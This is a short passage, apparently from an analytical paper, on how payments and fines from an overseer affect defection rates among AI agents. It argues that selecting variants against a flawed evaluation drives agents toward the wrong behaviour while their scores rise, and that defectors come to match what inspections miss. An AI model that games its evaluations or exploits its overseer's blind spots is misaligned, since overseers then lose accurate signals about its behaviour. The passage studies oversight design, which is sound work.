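The minimum payment leaves about a fifth of the agents defecting. Doubling it cuts defection to 1%, but rewards then cost twice as much as the cooperation is worth. Larger fines lower the overseer's spending at first because they remove defectors sooner.

Developers or agents may also try many variants and keep the best, in which case new versions are not random. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows that generating more variants speeds up improvement. But if the evaluation measures the wrong thing, more variants only make agents converge faster on the wrong behaviour, while their scores keep rising. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct this, but it may be slow. An overseer whose inspections consistently miss one kind of defection should therefore expect new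 defectors to be of that kind.
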